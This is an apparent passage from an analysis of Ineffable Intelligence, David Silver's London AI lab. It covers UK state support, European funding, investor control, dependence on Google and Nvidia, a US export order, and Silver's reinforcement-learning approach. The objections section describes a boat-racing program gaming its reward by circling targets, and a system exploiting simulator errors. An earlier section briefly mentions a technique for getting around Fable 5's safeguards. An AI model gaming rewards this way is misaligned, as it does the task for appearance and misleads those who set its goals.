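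Ineffable may have used this computing, but there is little evidence that it did. It was not among the six companies that received supercomputer time in April. In June, Andy Hazell, of the centre that runs Isambard-AI, listed Ineffable among the start-ups "building on UK infrastructure" in *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026). He gave no amount and described no project for Ineffable, although he did for two other companies. Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, from the same month, names four start-ups as Isambard-AI users. It mentions Ineffable separately, as a company supported by the fund and working with Nvidia on infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

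Sovereign AI wrote in August that it was supporting Ineffable with access to the supercomputers, which could mean that the company was using them or only that it was entitled to. Hazell's remark is the best evidence that Ineffable actually used them, since his employer runs the machine, but he may have been speaking loosely about the fund's companies as a group. Ineffable had also announced a computing partnership with Google Cloud in July.

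The public supercomputers have mattered more to smaller companies. Alistair Pullen, who runs the coding company Cosine, told NVIDIA that "access to Isambard enables the project, full stop". Cosine already had the staff and data to train a large model but had never had enough computing power. Ineffable can afford to rent computing power, so free time on the public machines saves it money but is unlikely to decide whether its research goes ahead.

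The state's Visa Reimbursement Scheme also refunds companies for the visa costs of bringing foreign specialists to research jobs in Britain. It covers application and sponsorship fees, the charge for using the National Health Service, the tax on employers who hire skilled workers from abroad, and the extra fee for a fast decision. A company in the fund's portfolio becomes eligible once the fund has completed its investment.

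Ineffable has not said whether it has claimed anything from the fund. It probably had little need to for its September hires. Five of the six came from companies headquartered in London and probably already had the right to work in Britain. Gorham, whose previous firm was in Seattle, is the most likely to have needed a visa if she moved. The refund would matter little to a company with $1.1 billion. The fund's one-day visa decisions could matter more, because a researcher with several job offers may not want to wait.

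### London and Paris

London is Europe's largest start-up centre, but its lead over Paris is less clear for frontier labs. British companies received almost half of all investment in European technology start-ups, according to Tech.eu figures in Euronews' *Which European countries are winning the tech funding race?* (2026). The article appeared in October and discussed a recovery after a slow summer, so the share may cover a few months rather than the whole year.

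Koopman (2026), in *Sequoia scraps London office as UK employees face axe*, cites government-commissioned Dealroom figures showing that British start-ups raised $23.7 billion of venture capital in 2025, a third more than in 2024. London companies received almost three quarters of that total. If London's share of British funding has stayed the same, the city accounts for about a third of European technology funding. Koopman also reports that London recently moved back above Paris in a global ranking of technology centres.

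These totals include every kind of technology company, and even the AI companies among them are mostly not frontier labs. The Sovereign AI Fund's own portfolio is a good example. Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* lists jobs at five companies:

- OLIX, which designs AI chips
- Cusp AI, which uses AI to find new materials
- Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind
- Callosum, which makes different kinds of chips work together
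- Ineffable

Only Ineffable is trying to build the most capable general AI. The UK government also calls Cosine a "frontier lab", but Cosine has the narrower aim of making coding models for defence and regulated industries.

London has at least three frontier labs (Google DeepMind, Ineffable and Metis), and Paris has at least two (Mistral and AMI). Including borderline cases would increase Britain's lead. Emulate is British, and Cursive is working on general learning agents. Odyssey builds world models, as AMI does, but divides its work between Britain and California. Recursive might also count, depending on how much of the company is in London.

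Paris labs have raised more money, however. In 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion and AMI €885 million by selling shares, a total of nearly €3.9 billion. That is about four times the €936 million Ineffable raised. If Emulate completed its round at the full $700 million (about €600 million), adding it to Ineffable's total would lower the ratio to about two and a half. Mistral also borrowed about €720 million and, unlike Ineffable and Metis, has models on the market.

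However, venture capital totals leave out DeepMind, London's most important lab, because Google funds it from its own budget. London has a stronger claim than Paris to be Europe's AI centre when judged by research done in the city, because DeepMind is one of the world's leading labs and its former staff are still starting new ones. Paris is ahead on large labs independent of the American technology companies, because Mistral is the only one in Europe with established products.

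### American investors close their London offices

On 4 November 2026, six months after co-leading Ineffable's round, Sequoia announced that it was closing its London office. *'We simply don't see the need'* (Dina, 2026) quotes the memo, signed by the firm's seven general partners. They wrote that Europe would continue to produce exceptional founders and companies, but that Sequoia could support them from the San Francisco Bay Area. They said the decision was not a judgement on the London team.

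The closure was part of a larger reorganisation. Sequoia also ended its Arc programme for young start-ups and its Scouts programme, combined its early-stage and growth teams, and dropped its Monday partner meeting. According to the memo, twenty years of expansion into different businesses and regions had created a hierarchy among the investors. Sequoia had just raised about $10 billion in new funds, so it was not short of money.

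Some of Sequoia's European investments had gone badly. According to a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, 凤凰网's *红杉资本关闭伦敦办公室撤离欧洲，称无需本地存在* (2026), the British chip company Graphcore sold itself to SoftBank in 2024 for less than it had raised from investors. The office had also been involved in a public dispute at the Swedish payments company Klarna, where Matt Miller, who had helped build Sequoia's European business, tried and failed to remove a former Sequoia leader from the board. Sequoia did not give any of this as a reason for leaving London.

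The Ineffable deal supports Sequoia's claim that it can manage without a local office. The same summary reports that Alfred Lin and Sonya Huang led the investment from San Francisco, and they signed the announcement rather than any of the London partners. They still had to fly to London to meet Silver. Flying Fish, which is not based in London, also won its place by visiting often. Both cases suggest that investors need to spend time with researchers but can do so without a permanent office.

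Andreessen Horowitz closed its London office in 2025, and 凤凰网 reports that another American investor, Coatue, left the city in 2024. Neither departure shows that the firm had given up on European AI. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invested in Mistral's €3 billion round in September 2026.

Many people in European technology will still take Sequoia's closure as "a vote of no confidence" (Butcher, 2026, *Sequoia shuts London office in shock European retreat*). Krudy replies that American investment in Europe is growing and that the 2026 total for European start-ups could pass the record levels of 2021 and 2022. AI companies had received 68% of the money so far that year, against PitchBook's forecast of 50%. The widely quoted American share of 70% probably overstates how much Americans supplied, but the growth in the total does not depend on that figure. Technology shares fell sharply in the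 week of the announcement, which is a better reason for caution because most of the year's deals came before then.

Like Brighton Park, the American firms Lead Edge Capital, FTV Capital and Sixth Street Partners have set up or enlarged offices in London, according to Krudy. General Catalyst instead merged with La Famiglia, a venture firm in Berlin, in 2023. Sequoia may find it easier to stay away because founders will seek out such a well-known firm.

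The growth in American investment is compatible with the closure of Sequoia's office, because investors can decide to fund a lab from somewhere else. London can keep its researchers while more of the decisions about their companies move to California. Koopman reports that Sequoia will increasingly make its European investment decisions at its headquarters there.

That change probably matters less to Silver than to founders without his reputation. Partners at a famous firm will cross the Atlantic more readily for the creator of AlphaGo than for an unknown researcher who needs $2 million. The unknown researcher benefits more from investors who live nearby and hear about new companies early.

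Some of Sequoia's London investors are staying in Europe. Luciana Lixandru, its first partner in Europe, turned down a move to San Francisco. She remains a partner and will keep her board seats, but will invest her own money in new European companies. Julien Bek is also staying, while Anas Biad is moving to San Francisco. Departing partners can become competitors, as Miller did when he founded Evantic after the Klarna dispute.

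## What investors and computing suppliers can control

American investors own only a minority of Ineffable, and David Silver almost certainly still controls it. The investors may be able to veto some decisions, but nobody has published the terms of their investment. The US government could probably disrupt the company's work faster than Sequoia could, because Ineffable rents its main computing from Google and that computing runs on Nvidia's chips.

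### Voting shares

Shareholders of a British company decide most questions by ordinary resolution, which needs more than half of the votes cast and is enough to remove a director. Changing the articles of association, the company's rulebook, takes a special resolution, which needs at least 75%. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes can therefore block changes to the articles, and one with more than 50% can normally decide who runs the company.

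If the "75%+" that CorpSignals listed for Ineffable's main owner, almost certainly Silver, refers to shares held before the round, his remaining stake depends on the exact figure:

- If he held exactly 75%, he now has about 59% (0.75 × 0.784).
- If he held everything, he now has about 78%.

He would have a majority in either case. The new investors could not block a special resolution even if they all voted together, although Flying Fish's earlier shares might bring the group close to 25%.

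Later funding rounds would weaken Silver's control. If investors bought another 20% of the company in each round, he would lose his majority in the next round if he now has 59%, and in the third if he has 78%. Founders can delay losing control by keeping shares that carry several votes each, as Google's founders did when their company listed.

Ineffable may already have more than one class of share. Its May filing on new shares was eight pages long, while its March and April filings were three pages each. Such filings must describe the rights of every class, so the extra pages could reflect special rights for the investors, or just a longer form.

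### Board seats

Directors appoint the chief executive, approve the budget and decide when to raise more money. Lead investors often ask for a board seat, which gives them a vote on these decisions and early knowledge of the company's problems.

CorpSignals listed only two directors in late May, a month after the round's announcement. One lived in Britain and the other in Canada, and their appointment dates match Silver's and Geordie Rose's. A British company must report a new director within 14 days, so a partner from Sequoia or Lightspeed who joined when the round closed should have been listed, unless CorpSignals' copy of the register was out of date. Rose left the board in July. The investors may have filled a seat since then, or they may have an unused right to appoint a director. They could also send an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote and does not appear on the register.

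A board's formal power is limited when the company's value lies in its staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud supplier, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Ineffable's investors would face a similar problem if they tried to overrule Silver, because they invested mainly on the strength of his record.

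### Vetoes and the terms of a sale

Venture investors usually protect a minority stake by requiring their consent for certain decisions, typically selling the company, borrowing heavily and issuing new shares that rank above theirs. An investor with 5% can use this veto to stop a sale, but not to force one or to tell the researchers what to work on.

Some contracts also contain a "drag-along" clause, which lets a specified majority make the other shareholders sell. Its effect depends on how the contract defines the majority. If a sale needs the approval of both the founder and the lead investors, neither side can impose it on the other.

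A company must file its articles at Companies House, so any special rights in them are public, but it can keep a separate shareholders' agreement private. In its notice of the round, Cooley gave the valuation and the lead investors but none of these terms.

Investors also often have a liquidation preference, the right to take their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Suppose Ineffable's investors have the ordinary version and another company buys Ineffable for $2 billion. Their 21.6% would be worth $432 million, so they would take back their $1.1 billion instead and leave $900 million for everyone else. Silver would bear most of the loss, and the investors would have less reason than he would to reject the offer. At any price above $5.1 billion, their percentage would be worth more than the money they put in, so they would take that instead.

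### The pressure to sell or list

Most venture funds are set up to last about ten years, after which the firm is supposed to return the money to its own investors. To do that, it has to sell its shares, so an investor that bought into Ineffable in 2026 will probably want a sale or a stock-market listing by the mid-2030s. If an American technology company makes the highest offer, or a New York listing is likely to bring a better price than a London one, European funds have much the same reason as American funds to prefer the American option.

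European lead investors might feel more political pressure at home to keep a lab European, but they also owe their own investors a return, so their backing alone may not be enough. Public investors and foundations such as the Wellcome Trust can wait longer for a return.

An American investor's veto could also keep Ineffable independent for longer if an offer came early. A founder might welcome a $6 billion sale a year after the seed round, while a venture firm that hoped to multiply its money by ten would want to refuse.

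### DeepMind after 2014

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The lab was about three years old and had earned very little. Its founders reportedly got Google to agree to ban military use of their technology and create an ethics board, and the lab stayed in London.

Google's purchase of DeepMind supports the British government's view that location matters. DeepMind was under American ownership when it built AlphaGo and AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Google paid for years of losses and, according to DeepMind's 2019 accounts, wrote off about £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. British investors might have been less patient. Silver and many of his new colleagues built their careers at DeepMind, so London is still benefiting from the lab twelve years after the sale.

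DeepMind's history also supports Prosus's argument about control. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence, and that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its Californian AI team, and made the Gemini models a priority. In 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to develop AI for weapons. The terms the founders negotiated in 2014 did not give them power over such decisions.

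Google could do all this because it owned all of DeepMind. No Ineffable shareholder except Silver is likely to hold close to a majority, so DeepMind is a better guide to what might happen after a sale of Ineffable than to what American investors can do now.

### Google and Nvidia as suppliers

On 16 June 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that Ineffable had chosen it as its "preferred cloud partner". Kahn dates the deal to July and says Heather Gorham helped secure it. Ineffable is to run one of the largest clusters of Google's A5X machines, which are built around Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that connects 72 AI processors. Google and Nvidia are shareholders in Ineffable, so some of the money they invested will return to them as payment for computing.

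Computing is especially important to a lab that uses no human data, because a superlearner has to produce its own experience while it learns. The same system has to run the model and train it, so if the machines stop, Ineffable loses its source of data as well as its means of training.

The cost of computing could soon give suppliers more influence. Arthur Mensch estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing brings in about $20 billion a year, which implies an annual price of about $20 million per megawatt. At that rate, renting 25 megawatts would cost $500 million a year, and Ineffable's seed round would pay for just over two years. Ineffable may have negotiated a lower price, and neither company has published the size of the cluster. But a lab that is running out of money may have to accept a supplier's terms, such as giving the supplier more shares in return for computing.

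When new chips are scarce, Google also has to divide them between its own lab, DeepMind, and paying customers, some of which compete with DeepMind. When a customer's contract ends, Google can raise its prices or decline to renew.

Ineffable has some protection against being locked in to Google Cloud, because a "preferred" partner is not necessarily the only one and other cloud companies also rent out Nvidia chips. Moving would be harder if Ineffable had written its software for Google's own AI chips. Silver said his company had compared suppliers and found Google Cloud the best fit for reinforcement learning. But he chose it partly for how it combines chips, networking and storage, and the more a lab relies on such a combination, the longer it will take to leave.

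Google Cloud's announcement mentions Ineffable's London base but not where the machines are or which country's law governs the contract. If the machines are in the United States, American authorities have direct power over them. If they are in Britain, British law applies to the site, but Google must still obey American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. US export rules can also still apply to American chips after they leave the country. Putting the cluster in Britain would therefore reduce Ineffable's exposure to the US government but not end it.

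### The American order of June 2026

Four days before the Google Cloud deal, the US government showed how quickly it could interrupt access to American AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was ordered on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

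Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for releasing future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

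Britain did not get an exemption, despite its alliance with the United States. Downing Street had asked for one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. The first exceptions, on 26 June, covered selected American organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

The order applied to finished models and did not affect rented chips, but its legal reasoning could still matter to Ineffable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated using a model over the internet as an export, which requires a licence. The department had advised in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access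 Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access to any item under its export rules, including advanced chips. Google might then need permission to rent those chips to a customer in London.

The department's current powers are in dispute. Mayer Brown notes that Congress would have little need for the bill if the department already had this authority, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Washington also has less reason to cut off a British research lab than to restrict a model that it believes can help hackers. The risk to Ineffable would grow if its system became powerful enough to cause similar alarm, and losing its computers would also do the most damage at that point.

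A country that wants sovereign AI therefore has to guard against losing access to finished models and against its labs losing the machines they need to train new ones. Local copies, like those Mistral's customers can run, protect only against the first of these losses. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that Britain concentrate on running frontier models locally and give up the "impossible task" of building its own frontier AI. Their plan depends on developers releasing their models or licensing them for local use, but the most advanced American labs mostly keep theirs on machines they control.

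If Ineffable succeeds, Britain could have a model of its own to run. But if the company still trained that model on Google's machines, it would remain exposed to the second danger. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) asks whether British policy amounts to sovereignty or "managed dependence", and Ineffable's present arrangement is closer to managed dependence. The British state's supercomputers would be harder for the US government to switch off, but they also use Nvidia chips and are far too small to replace a large commercial cluster for long.

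### What the British state can do

The British Business Bank's stake of about 0.4% gives it almost no voting power, and the Sovereign AI Fund's voting power is probably also small. A tiny shareholding can still carry strong rights if the investor negotiates them. The government holds one special share in each of BAE Systems, the defence company, and Rolls-Royce, the engine maker. These shares let it block certain changes to the companies' ownership rules.

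The public investors have announced nothing like that for Ineffable, nor any condition on its location or the safety of its AI. Sovereign AI describes the companies it supports as "built and anchored in the UK", and the British Business Bank wants them to stay, but neither statement binds Ineffable. The investment contract is private and could contain firmer terms. If it does, ministers missed an easy chance to answer critics of the American money by disclosing them. The Scaleup Europe Fund, by contrast, is open about what it expects in return for its money.

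It is surprising that safety was omitted, since Ineffable's stated aim is superintelligence. The British Business Bank even says that its investment is not an endorsement of the company or its products. As a shareholder, the state could have asked for outside testing or notice of dangerous results. A seed round is a good time to ask because the company has no established practices to change.

The UK government also has the right of first refusal to invest in some companies, but Ineffable is not known to be one of them. The government obtained this right from "a number of" the six start-ups that received supercomputer time in April (Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey), but did not say which. The right does not prevent a foreign takeover, and it is worth little when the fund cannot afford the funding round.

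Britain's strongest power comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block a purchase, attach conditions to it or reverse it. The Act applies to British and foreign buyers and to deals of any value, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act*. A buyer must notify the government before its stake passes 25%, 50% or 75% of a company that does certain work in 17 sensitive areas, including AI. If the buyer completes the deal without approval, the purchase is legally void, and Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) warns of civil and criminal penalties.

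Ineffable's seed round probably required no such notice, because all the investors together bought less than 25%. A takeover by Google or Nvidia probably would require one. The current rules cover AI for advanced robotics, for cyber security and for identifying or tracking people and things, and a system meant to learn everything from motor skills to science would probably fall within them. The government plans to narrow the definition, but Dechert says the change would exclude "off-the-shelf" AI for standard business tasks, a description that is unlikely to fit Ineffable's system.

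When Google bought DeepMind, ministers had no comparable law. Their main powers over mergers covered companies with a turnover above £70 million and deals that gave the merged company a large share of a market, and DeepMind would probably have met neither test. Today ministers could require the buyer to keep research in Britain as a condition of such a sale, if they could justify this on national security grounds. They could not block the sale merely because the profits would go to California.

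Ministers rarely use the Act. In the year to March 2026 they made nine final orders and prohibited one purchase, while 98.9% of deals went ahead without intervention, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). They have used it against Chinese-backed buyers in particular. According to BCLP's *UK investment screening*, investors with links to the Chinese state bought 80.2% of FTDI, a Scottish chip company, in December 2021, just before the Act came into force. The government later ordered them to sell. Blocking an American company would be politically much harder, particularly while Britain depends on American computing.

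A buyer could also get much of what it wanted without taking over the company. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI lab, and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company. Buying or licensing intellectual property does not require notice under the British Act, although ministers can still choose to examine such a deal. The Act gives them no power to stop Silver and his colleagues from resigning and taking jobs in California.

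## How far European labs are from the leaders

European labs are far behind the leaders in money, computing and model quality. Investors value Mistral at about 2% of OpenAI's valuation. Ineffable's seed round would cover roughly five days of Anthropic's computing bill. Mistral's newest model scores less than half as high as the best American models on an independent index, and Ineffable has no model to test. David Silver thinks a different way of training could make the funding gap matter less, but most of his evidence comes from games.

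### Money raised and valuations

In February 2026, Semafor put Mistral's $14 billion valuation at barely 2% of OpenAI's. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Mistral's $14 billion is 1.9% of that valuation.

Mistral's valuation was still 1.9% of OpenAI's in the autumn. Mistral's September round valued it at about $24 billion, and OpenAI raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Both valuations had risen by about 71%, but the difference between them grew from about $716 billion to more than $1.2 trillion.

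| Company | Latest valuation | Compared with OpenAI | New money in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | 120% | At least $79 billion |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 100% | At least $121 billion |
| Mistral | About $24 billion | 1.9% | About $3.5 billion from shares and $0.8 billion from loans |
| Ineffable | $5.1 billion | 0.4% | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | $4.5 billion | 0.4% | $1.03 billion |

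The American totals are minimums because they cover only OpenAI's two announcements and Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November. Anthropic's valuation comes from Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which also reports that 980 million shares were sold, about 956 million of them by the company. At $83 a share, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, and existing shareholders about $2 billion. Some reports value the company at $1.3 trillion, probably because they leave out shares it has promised to staff and others but not yet issued.

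OpenAI raised $11 billion in November by selling less than 1% of the company, while Ineffable sold about a fifth of itself to raise $1.1 billion. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, 120 times the $250 million it reportedly invested in Ineffable.

### What $1.1 billion buys in computing

Neither Ineffable nor Google has published the price of their cloud deal, but figures from Mistral allow a rough estimate:

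- Arthur Mensch's estimate of what AI computing earns implies a price of about $20 million per megawatt a year.
- At that price, $1.1 billion rents 55 megawatts for a year.
- Mistral Compute started with 450 Nvidia chips per megawatt (18,000 ÷ 40).
- 55 megawatts would therefore run about 24,750 chips for a year, at roughly $5 per chip per hour.

Buying the chips would give a similar estimate. Mistral's March loan works out at about $60,000 per chip if it covered the full cost and nothing else. At that price, Ineffable's round would pay for about 18,300 chips, with nothing left for electricity or salaries. Both estimates are based on older chips. Ineffable will use Vera Rubin models, which Stanciuc describes in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). Newer chips cost more and do more work.

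That is plenty of computing for research. Mistral trained its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At $5 per chip per hour, the run would have cost about $30 million, and Ineffable could afford about 37 such runs. Developing such a model costs much more, because a lab also pays for failed experiments, data and staff.

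Ineffable's $1.1 billion round is very small compared with a leading lab's spending. Anthropic's listing raised a total of $81.3 billion, and *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) says this covers the company's first year of computing costs. If the bill is close to that sum, Anthropic spends as much on computing every five days as Ineffable raised in its round. Much of this goes to answering customers' requests, which Ineffable doesn't have to do. But even if research took only a tenth of the total, Anthropic would be spending about $8 billion a year on it, more than seven times Ineffable's round.

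The spending is also a burden, because Anthropic will owe the money even if demand for its models disappoints. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion, and Cirrone and Chu describe deals that it cannot cancel. Ineffable is much freer to cut back, unless its contract with Google contains a similar commitment.

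### Where Mistral's newest model stands

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into one score called the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter. The fifth version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, puts 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are secret, so developers cannot train a model on them, even by accident.

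| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (American) | First place, above GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (American) | About 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google (American, with its main lab in London) | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (Chinese) | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (Chinese) | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (Chinese) | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview version | Mistral (French) | 25 |

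The American results are from mid-November, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Chinese ones are from October. Mistral's score of 25 is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article on another French site. It fits the older results, though. Downing reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) that Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on the previous version of the index, behind open models from four Chinese companies but ahead of every other model made outside the United States and China.

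The model did not get worse between the two versions of the index. Twelve models with weights that were already public, or planned to be, lost 12 to 16 points each, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. One possible reason is that the open models had done well on the old index partly because their training data contained the public test questions. The new science tests also lowered their scores. Most of the open models that Artificial Analysis tried scored under 10% on a set of scientific research tasks, while the best American model scored 63%.

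Mistral said at the October launch that Large 4 significantly outperformed any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe. The new index doesn't support this, since Le Fil IA puts Large 4 level with Meta's Muse Spark Open. Mistral improved the model's coding and reasoning before releasing the weights at the end of the month, so the final version may score higher, but it would need seven more points to match DeepSeek and Z.ai.

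Some customers will accept a weaker model in exchange for control. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models. But the Chinese open models offer the same protection against a sudden cut-off and score better. Mistral's remaining advantage is with customers who don't want a Chinese model or who want support from a European company.

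Money cannot be the whole explanation for Mistral's position, because Chinese labs have done better despite American restrictions on the chips they can buy. Europe is also not short of people who can build a leading model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its Gemini 4 Carbon is only about two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap of more than 35 points is between the leaders and Europe's independent labs.

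### Silver's argument for a different method

Silver set out his case in "The Era of Experience", the 2025 paper he wrote with Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. They begin with the shortage of new human text for training language models. A larger model can learn more from the same text, but the text cannot contain a theorem or a drug that nobody has discovered.

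"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that AI should produce its own data by acting in an environment. As the system improves, it reaches situations it could not reach before, so its data improve too. The paper also argues that rewards should come from the results of the system's actions. If a person scores a plan before anyone has carried it out, the system can only learn to produce plans that people already recognise as good.

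AlphaZero is his main historical example. DeepMind gave it the rules of a game and no human games to study. Its neural network looked at a position and produced a probability for each legal move, along with a prediction of the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). AlphaZero then improved by playing itself:

1. Before each move, it used the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search usually chose better than the network's first guess.
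2. When the game ended, it recorded the actual result.
3. It adjusted the network so that the move probabilities came closer to the search's choices and the predictions closer to the results.
4. The better network then guided a better search in the next games.

AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training. It played 44 million games against itself over the full nine hours.

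In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind applied the same idea to the learning method itself. They had a second neural network produce the update rule, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the agent's own network. Many agents used the rule to learn different games, and the researchers adjusted the second network to help the agents earn more reward. The resulting rule beat existing human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari video games. It also did well on games that weren't used to discover it.

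This is the most direct reason to think the money gap could matter less. If Ineffable found a learning rule that needed a tenth as much experience to learn the same amount, its $1.1 billion of computing would go as far as $11 billion does now. Nobody has shown a gain of that size outside games. Kahn also notes that automating AI research is a major aim of the large labs, which can run many more such searches.

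### Objections and Silver's replies

Most valuable work lacks the built-in score that games have, and an approximate score can teach a program the wrong lesson. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race.

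Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurable results, such as exam marks, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. They suggest that another network could combine these into a reward based on the user's request, and adjust it when the user is unhappy with the outcome. People could then correct a bad reward, at least when they notice the problem. This also brings some human judgement back into a method meant to go beyond it.

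In an earlier paper, "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that a simple reward can produce many abilities if the environment is rich enough. A squirrel that wants only food still has to learn to climb, recognise nuts and remember where it buried them. If the researchers are right, Ineffable would not need a separate reward for every skill. It would still need to choose a reward whose pursuit does no harm.

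Generating experience for a system to learn from can also take a lot of computing power or time. Even for board games, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's games and fewer than a hundred newer ones to train the network on them. A program can simulate a chess game perfectly in a fraction of a second, but a simulation of a chemical reaction may take hours and still be wrong. A system trained on that simulation may learn to exploit its errors. Real experiments avoid that problem but can take days or months.

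Silver's MuZero learned its own model of how each game worked and used it to plan, so nobody had to program a simulator. A superlearner could in principle do the same for a laboratory or a factory, although it would need enough real experience to make the model accurate. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experiments will limit how fast it learns, but they see this as a safety advantage because people would have more time to react. Early success is most likely in software and mathematics, which don't have this delay.

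The most serious challenge is that the large labs already combine human data with reinforcement learning. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls Ineffable an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it rejects large language models. In 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek took a language model trained on human text and rewarded it for correct final answers to mathematics problems. The model's score on an American school competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The leading labs have since applied this kind of training to research mathematics and science. In the October tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on forty hard questions in research-level physics.

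The human text helps because it lets a model succeed often enough to learn from rewards. If a proof has 20 steps, with ten possible choices at each, a system that chooses at random will find it on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it will almost never receive a reward. A language model that picks correctly nine times in ten will succeed in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), and reinforcement learning can build on those. AlphaZero did not face this problem, because many games end with a winner even when both players move at random. A superlearner would need to start with easier tasks or find another source of early rewards.

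Silver argues that the head start comes with a limit. He and Sutton imagine that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain the physical world through spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago would reason in Newton's terms. To overturn those ideas, either model would have to make predictions, test them and learn from the results. Go provides some support, since AlphaGo Zero became stronger than the versions that had studied human games.

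That answer gives a good reason to let AI test its ideas against the world, but a weaker one for removing human text altogether, because language models can also run experiments and learn from them. Silver's own AlphaProof got nearly all of its data from experience, but it started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work before generating 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. To justify Ineffable's stricter approach, a superlearner would have to outperform systems like AlphaProof on something other than a game.

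By early December 2026, Ineffable was not known to have published a paper, a model or a test result.

### If the method works

Ineffable's funding is probably enough to test Silver's idea at a useful scale. A clear success in one field, such as mathematics, might need only a small fraction of the computing power that Anthropic uses to serve its customers, so at that stage a better idea could matter more than a larger budget.

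Success would then make computing more important. Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that the AI methods that win are those that keep improving as computing power grows. A superlearner is meant to be such a method. Once other labs knew it worked, they could try to reproduce it with many times more chips, and Google DeepMind already has long experience in the field. Ineffable's advantage would last only as long as it could keep the important details secret or stay ahead in research. But it would also be able to raise far more money after such a result, which would narrow the funding gap.

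### The autumn market fall and the next round

The fall in technology shares in early November 2026 made investors more careful but did not stop them from funding AI labs. OpenAI completed its $11 billion sale that week at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 11% below the $1.4 trillion it had first sought, as Ehsan reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

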